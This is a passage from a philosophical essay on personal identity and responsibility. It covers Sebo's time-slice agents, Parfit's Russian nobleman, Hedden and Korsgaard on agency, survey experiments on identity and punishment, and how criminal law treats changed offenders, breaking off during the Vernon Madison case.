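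The argument is more convincing for some of these traits than for others. A man who attacked people because he enjoyed hurting them, and no longer would, has lost the attitude we blame him for. Tesink also includes impulse control among the capacities that blame depends on. But if he attacked people partly because he couldn't control himself, that was already a reason to blame him less. Improving his self-control makes him safer, but it is hard to see why it would make him less to blame for what he did before.

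## Responsibility and promises if each agent lasts a few seconds

Like Butler, Thomas Reid thought Locke's theory implied that nobody lasts from one moment to the next. If so, he wrote, "no man could be responsible for his actions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which he thought absurd. The usual reply is that people last longer than a moment. Jeff Sebo, in *Time slice agency and moral responsibility*, instead supposes that agents really are short-lived and argues that they can still be responsible for past actions.

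In Sebo's theory, a person lasts for decades, but the agent, who directly deserves the praise or blame for an act, lasts only four to eight seconds. He doesn't think the exact figure matters. A two-minute robbery would then involve 15 to 30 agents. One would demand the money, a later one would take it, and another would run out of the door. Since no agent commits the whole robbery, the problem of responsibility arises during the robbery itself.

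### How people answer for what others do

Sebo points out that people already answer for acts they didn't perform, and he describes four ways in which this happens.

One way to explain responsibility if each agent lasts a few seconds is through complicity. Sebo relies on Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, which says that people act as a group if each does her part at least partly because she intends them to act together. People can build a house together even if one pays for it, another lays the foundations and another puts up the walls, at different times and for different reasons. In the same way, a team of assassins is to blame for a killing, and each member is to blame for taking part. Sebo leaves open whether the getaway driver is to blame for the whole killing, only for the driving, or for something in between.

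People can also be indirectly responsible. If you hand someone a gun and should have foreseen that he would shoot somebody, you deserve some blame, though less than he does.

Criticizing someone's character doesn't require a causal link between that person and the harm. Sebo imagines identical twins with the same habits who both drive home drunk on the same night. One runs over a child. The other hasn't hurt anyone, but his family can fairly ask what the accident reveals about him.

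The last kind is liability, which can fall on people who neither caused an act nor would have been tempted by it. A president may owe an apology for a predecessor's war because she took on that duty with the office. Someone who learns that their inherited fortune came from drug dealing should give it up. Sebo also includes harm to innocent people as a by-product of punishing guilty ones. Courts that convict on imperfect evidence will convict some innocent people, and a woman who leaves a bad husband may hurt the children he was good to.

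### Successive governments of one country

A US administration has four or eight years, too little time to achieve much alone. It has to keep most of its predecessors' policies and choose new ones that its successors will accept or can't easily undo. This makes it complicit in much of what other administrations do. Sometimes both parties pursue the same aims, and sometimes each pursues its own over several decades.

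Sebo thinks that a person's successive agents are in a similar position, but depend on one another much more. An agent that lasts six seconds can't cook a meal or even finish a long sentence unless later agents continue what it began. It shares nearly all its predecessors' beliefs, aims and habits, and it can anticipate from the inside what its successors will do. A person may also have something like rival parties, such as a "work self" and a "family self" with somewhat different priorities.

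On this theory, bodily and mental continuity strengthen complicity and the other ties, but they don't make anyone responsible by themselves. So the time since a crime can matter even if agents last only seconds. A robber caught after five minutes is still carrying out the plan. The woman of 60 has abandoned it and wouldn't be tempted to rob a shop again, so her tie to the crime is mainly liability, for instance to repay the money.

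It is easier to be complicit in what happens later than in what has already happened. Someone who pays for a house helps to build walls that go up after her death. A man who joins a gang a week after a killing isn't complicit in that killing, even if he would gladly have helped. Agents that come into existence after a robbery seem to be in the same position as this man. They can be complicit in the rest of the plan, such as hiding the money, just as a new government that continues a war is to blame for continuing it. It is much harder to see how either could be complicit in what had already happened.

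### Three affairs

Sebo tests his theory on three versions of a story about a married man who has an affair. In each, Sebo asks what the man is responsible for once he is back home, by which time the agents who slept with someone else no longer exist.

In one version, the man always feels a little stifled by his family, though he doesn't quite admit it. He dresses well, exercises and goes out after work partly because doing so might lead to an affair, and eventually it does. He destroys the evidence, lies to his wife, remembers the affair fondly and would have another.

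In another, he is committed to his family except when he is at the bar with his friends. After an affair he feels terrible, but he hides it because he is afraid of losing his family. He still sometimes goes to places where it could happen again.

In the last version, an unusual trip to Las Vegas brings out a side of him he didn't know he had. He has an affair, goes home, tells his wife everything, apologises and makes sure he is never in that situation again.

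| What the man at home must answer for | Always inclined to an affair | Inclined only at the bar | Surprised by himself in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicity | In the affair and the lies | In the lies only | None |
| Indirect responsibility for the affair | Yes | Yes | No, he couldn't have foreseen it |
| Criticism of his character | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Liability | Full | Slightly less, since he takes no pleasure in the memory | Partial |

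In all of these versions, the man must do more than say that someone else had the affair. But Sebo thinks that the man at the bar and the man in Las Vegas can reasonably add, after apologising, that they were "someone else" at the time. The wife might accept this and still want a divorce, which would punish the husband's cheating self and harm his normal self as a by-product. Sebo says much the same about a man who misses important meetings because his depression returns despite treatment. His boss might fire him without blaming the man who comes back to apologise.

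Sebo concludes that short-lived agents explain these judgements at least as well as lasting ones do, and perhaps better. But the cases don't seem to favour either theory. They differ in whether the man planned the affair, could have foreseen it or lied about it. Sebo suspects that people who believe in lasting agents would have to invent many more conditions for responsibility to match his results, but they already think that planning, foresight and lying affect blame.

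The case of the man who is always inclined to have an affair also depends on later selves being complicit in earlier acts. Sebo says that all the man's temporal selves are complicit in the affair because they share the intention to have it. That is plausible for the agents who went to the gym beforehand and for those who lied that night. But an agent who exists ten years later took no part in the affair, even if he shares the attitude.

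### Whether liability is a kind of blame

Sebo's theory implies that the man who comes home from Las Vegas is not to blame for the affair. He apologises on behalf of the whole person, as a president might apologise for an earlier war. His wife would probably find this inadequate. A mother can sincerely apologise for a window her son broke, but the neighbour has no reason to resent her for breaking it. The wife resents her husband for having slept with someone, and telling her that she may criticise his character and expect him to make amends doesn't help much.

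Sebo accepts from the start that only the agent who did something is responsible for it in the narrow sense. His argument shows that apologies, compensation and divorce could still make sense if agents were short-lived, but not that resentment could, at least when the resented agent had no part in the act.

Punishment is a greater difficulty. A year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so a year in prison would fall on roughly four to eight million agents, counting the nights, and none of them would have been in the shop. Sebo admits that people don't normally call it "responsibility" when someone innocent suffers as a by-product of punishing the guilty. The comparison with courts is also doubtful, because we tolerate a few wrongful convictions only in return for convicting many guilty people. If the agents who committed the robbery lasted only seconds, a court could never punish them, so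 the harm to their successors wouldn't be a by-product of punishing anyone guilty.

Sebo could answer that most of the later agents *are* guilty, because they are complicit. For crimes that are over, this again requires that agents can be complicit in something that ended before they existed.

A court could also justify prison without appealing to guilt. Parfit noted that whether to reform or detain a convict depends on what he is like now. Deterrence depends on whether potential criminals care about their later selves, and most presumably do. These reasons would still apply if agents lasted six seconds, but they don't imply that anyone deserves prison.

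### The Russian nobleman

Parfit also asked what happens to promises when the people who make them change. He suggested that a person can bind only himself by promising, so if he is now only weakly connected to the man who made a promise, it is more plausible that he isn't bound by it. Changes in the person who receives the promise need not cause the same problem, because I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise you that I will help your children.

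His main example is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document.

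Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the other person from it. There are exceptions when something such as an addiction clouds the recipient's judgement, but Parfit stipulates that the husband's mind is clear. Parfit thinks the wife might still feel bound, because the young man she promised is no longer there to release her. Doing what her husband now asks would seem to her a betrayal of the man she married.

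Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the story is inconsistent, because if one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. His case differs from that of people who give away property their heirs would have liked to keep, because they own it when they give it away and he didn't yet own the estates.

Beck adds that the wife has presumably changed over the same twenty years, so her own promise may have lapsed. If the loss of her husband's ideals counts as his death, she is his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. Wedding vows that covered all the husband's later selves would avoid this difficulty, but nothing similar could bind the wife's later selves. Beck also notes that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so if the wife still has some obligation to the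 young man, her husband would seem to have some power to release her from it.

These objections count against treating the two selves as separate people in every respect, which Parfit didn't do. He said his view of identity makes such claims more plausible but doesn't entail them, and that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents. The wife's loyalty also makes sense without any theory of selves, since a woman can feel bound by a promise to a husband who has changed, much as a widow can feel bound by a promise to her dead husband.

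The example needs selves that last for years. If agents lasted six seconds, the young man who asked for the promise would be gone before his wife finished making it. Sebo's theory would have to explain promises by liability, perhaps in the way that governments honour treaties signed by earlier governments. He says that a person's agents have to commit to taking responsibility for one another, because most projects and relationships depend on it. But this doesn't help with an agent who wants to break a promise. If an earlier agent made the commitment, we still need to know why it binds this one, and if each agent makes it afresh, this one can decline. Fairness may give the agent a reason to keep the promise if it has benefited, for example by driving a car that an earlier agent promised to pay for, but not every promise brings a benefit.

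### Rational at a time

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have both defended the view that rationality doesn't fundamentally depend on a person lasting over time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden claims that what you ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. He also claims that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

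Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who disagree in the same ways do not. This suggests that people must be consistent with themselves over time in a way they needn't be with others. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence is the same all day, and it can't support all of his opinions.

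This reply assumes that a body of evidence supports only one set of opinions. If the evidence leaves room for choice, each of Frank's opinions might be reasonable when he holds it. The problem would then seem to be his constant switching, which a rule about single moments can't forbid.

The dispute also affects the standard rule for learning from evidence, called conditionalization. If H is a hypothesis and E is what you have just learned, the rule is

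P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

where P₀ is your confidence before learning E and P₁ is your confidence afterwards. Suppose a doctor thinks at breakfast that a patient would have a 60% chance of having flu if a test came back positive. When it does, the rule tells her to be 60% confident, because of what she thought at breakfast. Hedden would tell her to believe whatever her present evidence supports. If her opinion at breakfast was sensible, that is also 60%.

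He prefers his rule partly because it doesn't require a theory of identity. He imagines a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. What the copy in Los Angeles should believe depends on her evidence, and it doesn't seem to matter whether she is the traveller. His other reason is that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which he takes to be one's present mental state, so past experiences matter only through their effects on that state. This is plausible only if the present state includes stored memories and beliefs, since the doctor isn't thinking about most of her medical knowledge when she reads the result.

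Hedden's claims are about rationality, and he says they are compatible with the view that a person is wholly present throughout their life. Someone can accept all of them and still believe that people last for eighty years.

Critics reply that thinking takes time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rational requirements govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't apply to these requirements. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, concedes that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

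Plans are another difficulty. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of finishing a degree, which seems to need a stable commitment to a subject. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality requires us to fill in the details of our partial plans over time. For example, a man who intends to make a will might reasonably decide each day to do it tomorrow, and die without one. It is hard to say on which day he made a mistake. Hedden could reply that once the man knows he keeps postponing it, that knowledge is part of his present evidence and gives him a reason to do it today. This explains a good deal, though perhaps not why he should have kept to the plan in the first place.

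### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues that people have to regard themselves as lasting agents, whatever the metaphysics of persons turns out to be. She begins by asking why someone is one agent even at a single time. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy, one patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. The two halves of a brain have to work together because they share one body, which could do nothing if they always sent it contradictory orders. A person who deliberates also has to think of herself as choosing among her desires, rather than waiting to see which one wins.

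Korsgaard then extends this to a whole life. Most of what people care about, such as careers and friendships, takes a long time, and they can pursue it only by treating the future as their own. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person. She also revises Parfit's comparison of people with nations. For her, a nation is a group with a shared history, while a state is a group that has adopted a way of making decisions and planning together. People who share a territory need to form a state, and the parts of a mind that share a body have an even more urgent need to form an agent.

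Sebo could accept much of this and say that successive agents co-operate because they have to. Korsgaard considers a similar suggestion and replies that it assumes the present self has reasons separate from those of later selves. She thinks that a person must identify with some aim or principle to choose anything, and that nearly any aim concerns the future. She concludes that the idea of a merely present agent has no clear content.

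Long-term aims don't necessarily require a long-lasting agent. Medieval masons worked on cathedrals they knew they wouldn't live to see finished. They had to care about the building, but they didn't have to expect to finish it themselves. A short-lived agent could care about a career or a marriage in the same way.

Her argument is more convincing against agents that last only seconds. The mason could at least decide to lay a stone and then lay it. Dietz (2018) points out in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?* that reflection and deliberation take time, so a momentary part of a person may be too brief to be an agent. Six seconds is long enough for a snap decision, but not for someone to think over whether to leave her husband. Dietz finds it attractive to regard longer parts of a person, such as someone in their twenties, as agents. He notes that if you travelled back in time and met your younger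 self, the two of you could play a two-player card game.

Korsgaard thinks we have to see ourselves as lasting agents when we decide what to do. She doesn't claim to have shown that people really last, and her view is compatible with Parfit's account of what a person consists in. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, criticises Kantian replies of this kind, which separate Parfit's metaphysics from his moral conclusions. Korsgaard's argument also concerns choices still to be made. The woman in the cell has to treat tomorrow's plans as her own, but it isn't obvious that planning for tomorrow commits her to any view of what happened forty years ago.

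Korsgaard's account does cover the past, because she thinks it matters how a person came to change. Changes that someone brings about herself, even by choosing surgery to overcome cowardice, can preserve the kind of continuity Korsgaard cares about, while changes imposed from outside do not. This conflicts with Khoury's view that losing the attitudes behind a crime reduces blame however they are lost. If the woman reformed by her own efforts, Khoury would consider her less to blame, whereas Korsgaard's account gives the woman a reason to regard the robber's life as still her own.

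It also bears on the Russian couple. If the husband gave up socialism after thinking it over, the change was his own, and he has a good claim to be the man who can release his wife from her promise. He wouldn't have that claim if someone had altered his brain. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people who change because of tragedy or trauma. Parfit says only that the Russian's ideals faded, which might mean that he reconsidered them or that he grew used to the idea of being rich.

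## Survey experiments on identity, blame and punishment

Philosophers often base arguments on what most people would say about a case, for example that a prince goes wherever his memories go, or that a reformed murderer deserves leniency. Researchers test such claims by giving a few hundred people a short story, with one detail changed for some of them. If the groups answer differently, the changed detail is probably the reason. Most of the studies below paid Americans a small amount to take part online, usually through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short tasks.

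### The traits that seem to matter most

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked which parts of the mind people consider most essential to being the same person. In the first of five studies, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant with brain damage. Surgeons repair his brain with new tissue. Each person read one outcome and rated how far they disagreed that the patient was "still Jim", from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he had lost all his memories and when he had lost all his desires. The average was above 4 only when he had lost his moral conscience, at 4.8.

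Three of the other studies also compared moral traits with memories, and moral traits came out ahead each time.

| What people imagined | People | Moral traits | Memories | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pill that removes one trait | 209 | 60.7 | 39.2 | How much the person changes, 0 to 100 |
| A soul that moves to a new body | 318 | 4.73 | 4.21 | Agreement that the trait goes with the soul, 1 to 7 |
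| An old friend, not seen for 40 years | 79 | 62.3 | 36.1 | Effect on his "true self", 0 to 100 |

In the remaining study, 118 people read that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived. People chose each of ten moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, more often than any of ten other traits, such as intelligence and humour.

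Some memories mattered a good deal. In the pill study, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, compared with 22 for memories of commuting to work. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, more than the average moral trait, compared with 19 for the ability to recognise celebrities. People seem to care most about whatever affects a person's relationships, which fits what relatives of people with dementia told the same researchers a year later.

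The friend in the last study was 25 when the participant supposedly last saw him, so he has had about as long to change as the woman arrested for a robbery she committed at 20. People rated how much each change would alter him, giving 61 out of 100 to becoming honest and 48.5 to having faded childhood memories. By that standard, the woman changed more by going from thief to church bookkeeper than by forgetting the robbery, though Locke would have said the opposite.

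The basic result seems reliable. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication, with added comparisons with ideology and religion. It is less clear what the result means, because a score of 61 out of 100 can't measure numerical identity, which has no degrees.

### Getting better and getting worse

Philosophers have often used the case of Phineas Gage, the injured railway foreman, to show that a large enough change seems to end a person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected it mattered that Gage had changed for the worse. He told roughly 70 people about a kind Phineas who becomes cruel after the accident, and a similar number about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. To make the question about numerical identity, he asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether they agreed with Art, who thinks that one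 man has changed (1), or Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists (7).

The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Change for the worse made him seem more like someone else, but both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so most people probably thought that Phineas survived either way.

A second experiment, also with 140 people, used Parfit's Russian, who wants to give his land to the peasants and later changes his mind. Tobia compared this with a reversed story, in which the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. The averages were 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. This evidence is weaker, because Art and Bart now also disagreed about whether the husband could release his wife from her promise. The peasants get the land if Bart is right in the original story and if Art is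 right in the reversed one, so someone who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would have given the same pattern of answers.

The first experiment doesn't have this problem, but the philosopher Vilius Dranseika raised a different one in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*. People may expect each other to improve morally as they grow older, so a fall into cruelty may look like a bigger change than an equal rise into kindness. Dranseika ran a small pilot study to test this, but nearly everyone rated both changes as very large, so the ratings couldn't show whether one seemed bigger.

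In related work, psychologists reported in 2014 that people are more likely to credit a good change than a bad one to someone's "true self". Lee and Feldman replicated the finding with about 800 people in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025). Their *Reply to decision letter #372*, written for the reviewers, gives average ratings of 68.4 for morally good changes and 54.9 for bad ones. If people think that goodness was there all along, they may see a cruel man who becomes kind as finally being himself.

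### Whether people are only rating likeness

In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that this line of research confuses likeness with identity. People may well call Jim a different person once he has lost his conscience, but they surely don't think that his debts are cancelled or that he needs a new passport. The confusion is easy in English because "the same person" can mean either. Lithuanian has separate phrases, *tas pats* for numerical sameness and *toks pats* for likeness. When Dranseika and a colleague used both phrases with Lithuanians, people were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

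Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection in *The moral self and moral duties*. They reasoned that we owe special duties to our mothers because of who they are, not what they are like, so if people were only rating likeness, their sense of duty shouldn't change. They asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. Some read that both patients' minds were unaffected, some that both had lost their memories, and some that both had lost their consciences. In each scenario, there was only enough medicine to save one patient.

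When minds were unaffected, 18% of respondents said that neither patient was their loved one, compared with 32% after memory loss and 40% after the loss of conscience. The shares who would save neither patient were 7%, 5% and 23%, respectively.

In a second study, 288 people read the same story but had to decide whether to take a patient home and nurse them until death. This time people's judgements of identity hardly depended on what the patient had lost, but they still felt less duty to a loved one who had lost either memories or conscience. This is a problem for the researchers' method, because it shows that a sense of duty can weaken while judgements of identity stay the same. For example, a woman might feel that she owes less to a brother who no longer cares whether she lives or dies, without doubting that he is her brother.

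In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked directly about debts. In their story, J borrows $10,000 from a bank and gets a speeding ticket on the way home. An accident then damages J's brain, and after surgeons repair it, J has either no conscience or no memory of how to swim. Half of the 289 participants rated how much J had changed, and their ratings were much higher when J had lost the conscience. But 87% of all participants said J still had to repay the loan and 92% said J still had to pay the ticket, and what J had lost made no difference to either answer.

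This strongly supports Starmans and Bloom. Another possible reading is that people think J really has been replaced but that debts belong to a body, whoever is in it. To test this, the researchers gave 300 people a story in which surgeons swap the brains of Jane, who owes $2,000, and Anne, who doesn't, and asked which woman's bank account the money should come from. Forty-three people cancelled the debt. Of the rest, half took all the money from the account Jane held before the operation, 21% took it all from Anne's, and the others divided it.

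The researchers concluded that half of these people thought the debt stayed with Jane's body. But someone who believes Jane is now in Anne's body could reasonably think she still owns her old account, and would then also take the money from it. A later question avoids this problem. The researchers told a larger sample, chosen to resemble American adults, that John had a 20-month prison sentence to serve when surgeons swapped his brain with Adam's. Of those who understood the story, 41% sent the man with John's brain to prison for the whole term, and 11% sent the man with John's body. Many of the others divided the months between the two men, although on any of the usual theories doing so imprisons an innocent man. They may have been unsure and hedged.

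In their final study, Protzko and colleagues compared 679 ordinary people with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were somewhat more likely to say that John was wherever his body was (40%, against 32%). The researchers point out that people who enforce obligations for a living need a test that outsiders can check, and a body is easier to check than a mind.

### Thirty years after the drunk drive

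Parfit suggested that the law may set time limits on prosecution partly because mental links weaken over time. Mott, in *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, asked whether ordinary people think this way. In the first of five studies, 275 people read about John, who usually waits until he is sober before driving home from a bar. One night he drives drunk and weaves across the road, but gets home without hitting anything. The police find a video that identifies him with certainty and arrest him, either the next day or some years later, up to thirty, depending on the version. People rated from 1 to 7 whether it was right to arrest and punish him.

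Support for punishment fell as the time gap grew, with a standardised coefficient (β) of −0.32. When the gap was one standard deviation longer, ratings were on average about a third of a standard deviation lower. The gap accounts for about 10% of the variation in ratings (the square of the coefficient), so most of the variation came from other factors.

Mott also asked about three possible explanations. People chose a pair of circles, from completely separate to completely overlapping, to show how connected John was to the man who had driven drunk. They also rated whether John now had a right to stop worrying about arrest, which lawyers call a right to repose, and whether he would have been less likely to drive drunk if he had known that punishment would come after that gap.

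The results allow a rough division of the fall in support:

1. A longer gap lowered judged connectedness by 0.30, and each unit of connectedness added 0.19 to support for punishment. Multiplying these gives 0.06.
2. A longer gap strengthened the felt right to be left in peace by 0.30, and each unit of this lowered support by 0.68, which gives 0.20.
3. The gap lowered support by a further 0.06 that neither of these explains.

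These add up to 0.32. Connectedness accounted for just under a fifth of the fall, and the right to be left in peace for nearly two-thirds. Deterrence accounted for almost none of it.

The larger share is less informative than it looks. Saying that John has a right to stop worrying about punishment is very close to saying that nobody should punish him, so the link between the two ratings is unsurprising. Mott also mentions that some people may have taken the question to be about the legal time limit. The smaller share is weak for a different reason, which is that people rated the punishment before choosing the circles. Someone who had already decided to let John off could have chosen circles that placed him further from his past to justify the decision.

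In the second study, John's friend Alex finds out what he did and criticises him severely. The 277 participants also thought the criticism less appropriate the more time had passed (β = −0.27). Since no court is involved, worries about old evidence or slow police work can't fully explain this. Clarke's comparison of resentment with grief doesn't explain it either, because Alex has not spent years resenting John. Something about John, or about the time itself, seems to make people more lenient.

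The other three studies kept the time fixed and instead varied whether John changed. He shoplifts an MP3 player in his first year of college, when he is either a punk with a mohawk or an athlete, and someone finds out four years after he graduates. By then he has become the other type in some versions and stayed the same in others.

| Who finds out | People | What they judged | Share of variation due to John's change |
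|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 245 | Whether the criticism was right | About 7% |
| The police | 242 | Whether punishment was right | About 3% |
| The police | 249 | Whether punishment was right | About 4% |

In each study, people judged John more leniently if he had changed since shoplifting, and saw him as less connected to the person who shoplifted. The last study also asked whether he had become a better person. People thought he had if he changed from punk to athlete, but not if he changed from athlete to punk, and these ratings did not explain their leniency.

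This looks more like Parfit's view than Khoury's. Khoury thinks that only the attitudes behind an act matter to whether someone is still to blame, and a taste for football has nothing to do with shoplifting. The effect came from change in general, not only from giving up punk, though the punk's songs about resisting authority are arguably relevant to shoplifting. The effect on punishment is small and may not apply to serious crimes. Mott deliberately chose offences with no injured victim, and suggests that people may see murder or rape as defining someone even after they find new friends.

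These results and Tobia's together create a puzzle. If people who improve seem more like the same person than people who get worse, and if connectedness makes punishment appropriate, then reformed offenders should seem to deserve *more* punishment than offenders who have become worse. Mott says that such a finding would be shocking, and the most likely solution is that people judge connectedness differently when the change is moral. They may see a woman's theft as an aberration if she later became honest, but as an early sign of her later conduct if she went on to commit worse crimes.

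### Telling people that the self changes

In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues changed what people believed about themselves. In one experiment, 182 people read a passage saying either that a person's core identity changes radically around the end of college or that it is fixed by the end of adolescence. They then imagined that they had cheated on an exam a week or a year ago, and rated how much punishment they would deserve if the school found out now. The passage made no difference for cheating a week ago, but for cheating a year ago, people who had read that identity changes thought they deserved less punishment.

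In the other experiment, 132 people read one of the same passages and rated how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or in a year. The passage had no detectable effect on their ratings. This fits Bernard Williams's argument that a change of character does not protect against the fear of pain, and the researchers concluded that people use two ideas of a person, one based on traits and one closer to the living body. The results of an earlier survey by Nichols and Bruno also suggest that people use two ideas. More than 80% of participants rejected the claim that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. But when other participants imagined an operation that would erase their memories and personality, most said that they would feel painful injections given afterwards.

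The root canal result is weaker than the exam result. With 132 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and people may not feel much anxiety about an imagined root canal. Reading that people change also gives participants a convenient excuse to believe they deserve less punishment, but no comparable excuse to be calm about a root canal.

People seem to believe that they have changed a lot but will change relatively little from now on. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported this pattern at every age among more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, while others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their present favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay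 $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier.

Some of this gap might come from people exaggerating how much they have changed, since memory is unreliable, rather than underestimating how much they will change. Either way, the gap matters for blame and promises. A 30-year-old may feel distant from the 20-year-old self who did something shameful, and so less answerable for it, yet make promises without hesitation that their 40-year-old self will have to keep.

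### Monks who deny the self

Reading one paragraph about personal change is a weak test of what it would be like to believe that no one persists over time. In 2018 Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield published a study of people who had learned this as a doctrine. They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners. They expected the monastics to fear death less and be more generous than the other groups, because Parfit had written that his own view of persons made death seem less bad to him and made him more concerned for others.

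The monastics denied more firmly than any other group that the self continues, but they also feared death significantly more than any other group. The researchers also asked people whether they would give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer, and the monastics were the least willing.

This is strong evidence that accepting the doctrine isn't enough to remove the fear of death. It doesn't show that the doctrine causes fear, because monastics differ from other people in many ways. Buddhists who spend years contemplating death and a possibly bad rebirth may have more vivid fears, and some may want a longer life to make progress towards liberation. A Buddhist could also say that agreeing with the doctrine is only the start, and that attachment to a self goes much deeper than opinion. Vasubandhu himself thought that people who had not reached liberation act in the hope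 of their own future happiness.

The result is still discouraging for anyone attracted to the momentary view. Pollock thought people should give up attitudes that depend on a mistaken idea of the self, but the monastics had not done so, despite having better training for it than almost anyone.

### Whether the answers are biased

Williams's two descriptions of one procedure seem to lead people to contradictory verdicts, and some philosophers have concluded that a bias is at work and that thought experiments about identity are worthless. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports a survey that looked for the contradiction. Of the 1,517 people recruited, the 733 who correctly answered questions about the story were kept. Some imagined doctors moving their brain into a new body, and others imagined doctors wiping their brain to stop an infection. In each story the procedure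 either succeeded or went wrong, and painful injections either followed or didn't. People then said whether they would survive or, in the versions with injections, whether they would feel the pain.

In all eight versions most people said they would survive, even when neither their mind nor their body continued. Failure made some difference. In the brain transplant without injections, for example, fewer people thought they would survive if their memories and values had been lost, though most still did.

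The researchers then tried to shift these answers with a further 1,109 people, again after excluding just over half of the participants. Some read that no stream of consciousness would connect them with whoever woke up. Others read a version in which scientists with no interest in whether the patient survived replaced the doctors, or in which the person who woke up had a new name. Most people still said they would survive. The researchers saw no contradiction and so no reason to suspect a general bias. They suggest that people may have a very undemanding idea of survival, such as the survival of a soul that needs neither memories nor a particular body.

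There is a more ordinary explanation. A doctor who asks whether a patient survived an operation usually wants to know whether the patient is alive, and in every version somebody wakes up alive. Similarly, people who are asked "will you feel the pain?" are led to imagine the pain from within, and therefore as their own. The study counts against the claim that people contradict themselves in these cases, but it is less clear that their answers were about personal identity.

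### What a survey can't settle

Most people could think that John deserves less punishment after thirty years and be wrong. Surveys are useful against a philosopher who argues from what everyone believes, because some people may not believe it, but not against one who thinks that everyone is wrong. Protzko and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten people think a woman who has changed greatly should still repay her loan, but Vasubandhu and the stage theorists never denied that people talk and act as if persons last. They have their own explanation of why it is sensible to collect the debt.

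The surveys about punishment also do not settle the main dispute about blame. Mott asked whether it was right to punish John and whether Alex was right to criticise him. Khoury and Matheson would say that people answered no because John is now less to blame. Clarke would say that John is as much to blame as ever, and that people answered no because there are good reasons to leave an old offence alone. Both explanations predict the same ratings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask both whether John is as guilty as he was on the night and what anyone should do about it. People who have never needed that distinction might give the same answer to both questions.

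## Criminal law and the offender who has changed

If the woman of 60 were tried for the robbery, the prosecutor would show that her fingerprints match those on the till, and her lawyer might dispute the match. The court would not ask how much of the robber's mind she has kept, and nobody would call a witness to say that she had become someone else. Diamantis (2019) says in *Limiting Identity in Criminal Law* that American courts decide who committed a crime by finding out whose body committed it, and reports that no court has ever cited Parfit.

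Her character now could still help her. A judge might give a reformed woman a shorter sentence, but only as leniency towards the robber.

A defendant's present mental state matters to the court mainly because she has to be fit for trial. In the United States, she must be able to understand the proceedings and consult a lawyer rationally. Forgetting the crime does not usually make someone unfit. In 1959 an English appeal court heard the case of Günther Podola, who had shot a policeman and said he remembered nothing about it. The judges held that even genuine amnesia would not stop a trial if the defendant could follow it. Locke would have said that a man who could never recover the memory was a different person from the killer.

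### A murderer who cannot remember the murder

Vernon Madison shot and killed a police officer, Julius Schulte, in Alabama in 1985, and a court sentenced him to death. Three decades later he had a series of strokes, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing. According to Diamantis, he kept asking for someone to tell his mother about his stroke, although she had died years before.

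The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that this rules out executing a prisoner who has become insane, and in 2007 it explained that the prisoner must have a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. Two psychologists examined Madison. His lawyers' expert reported that he understood what an execution was but not why Alabama wanted to execute him. The court's expert reported that he could discuss his case accurately and had no delusions, but didn't mention the dementia. An Alabama judge accepted the second report and found him competent.

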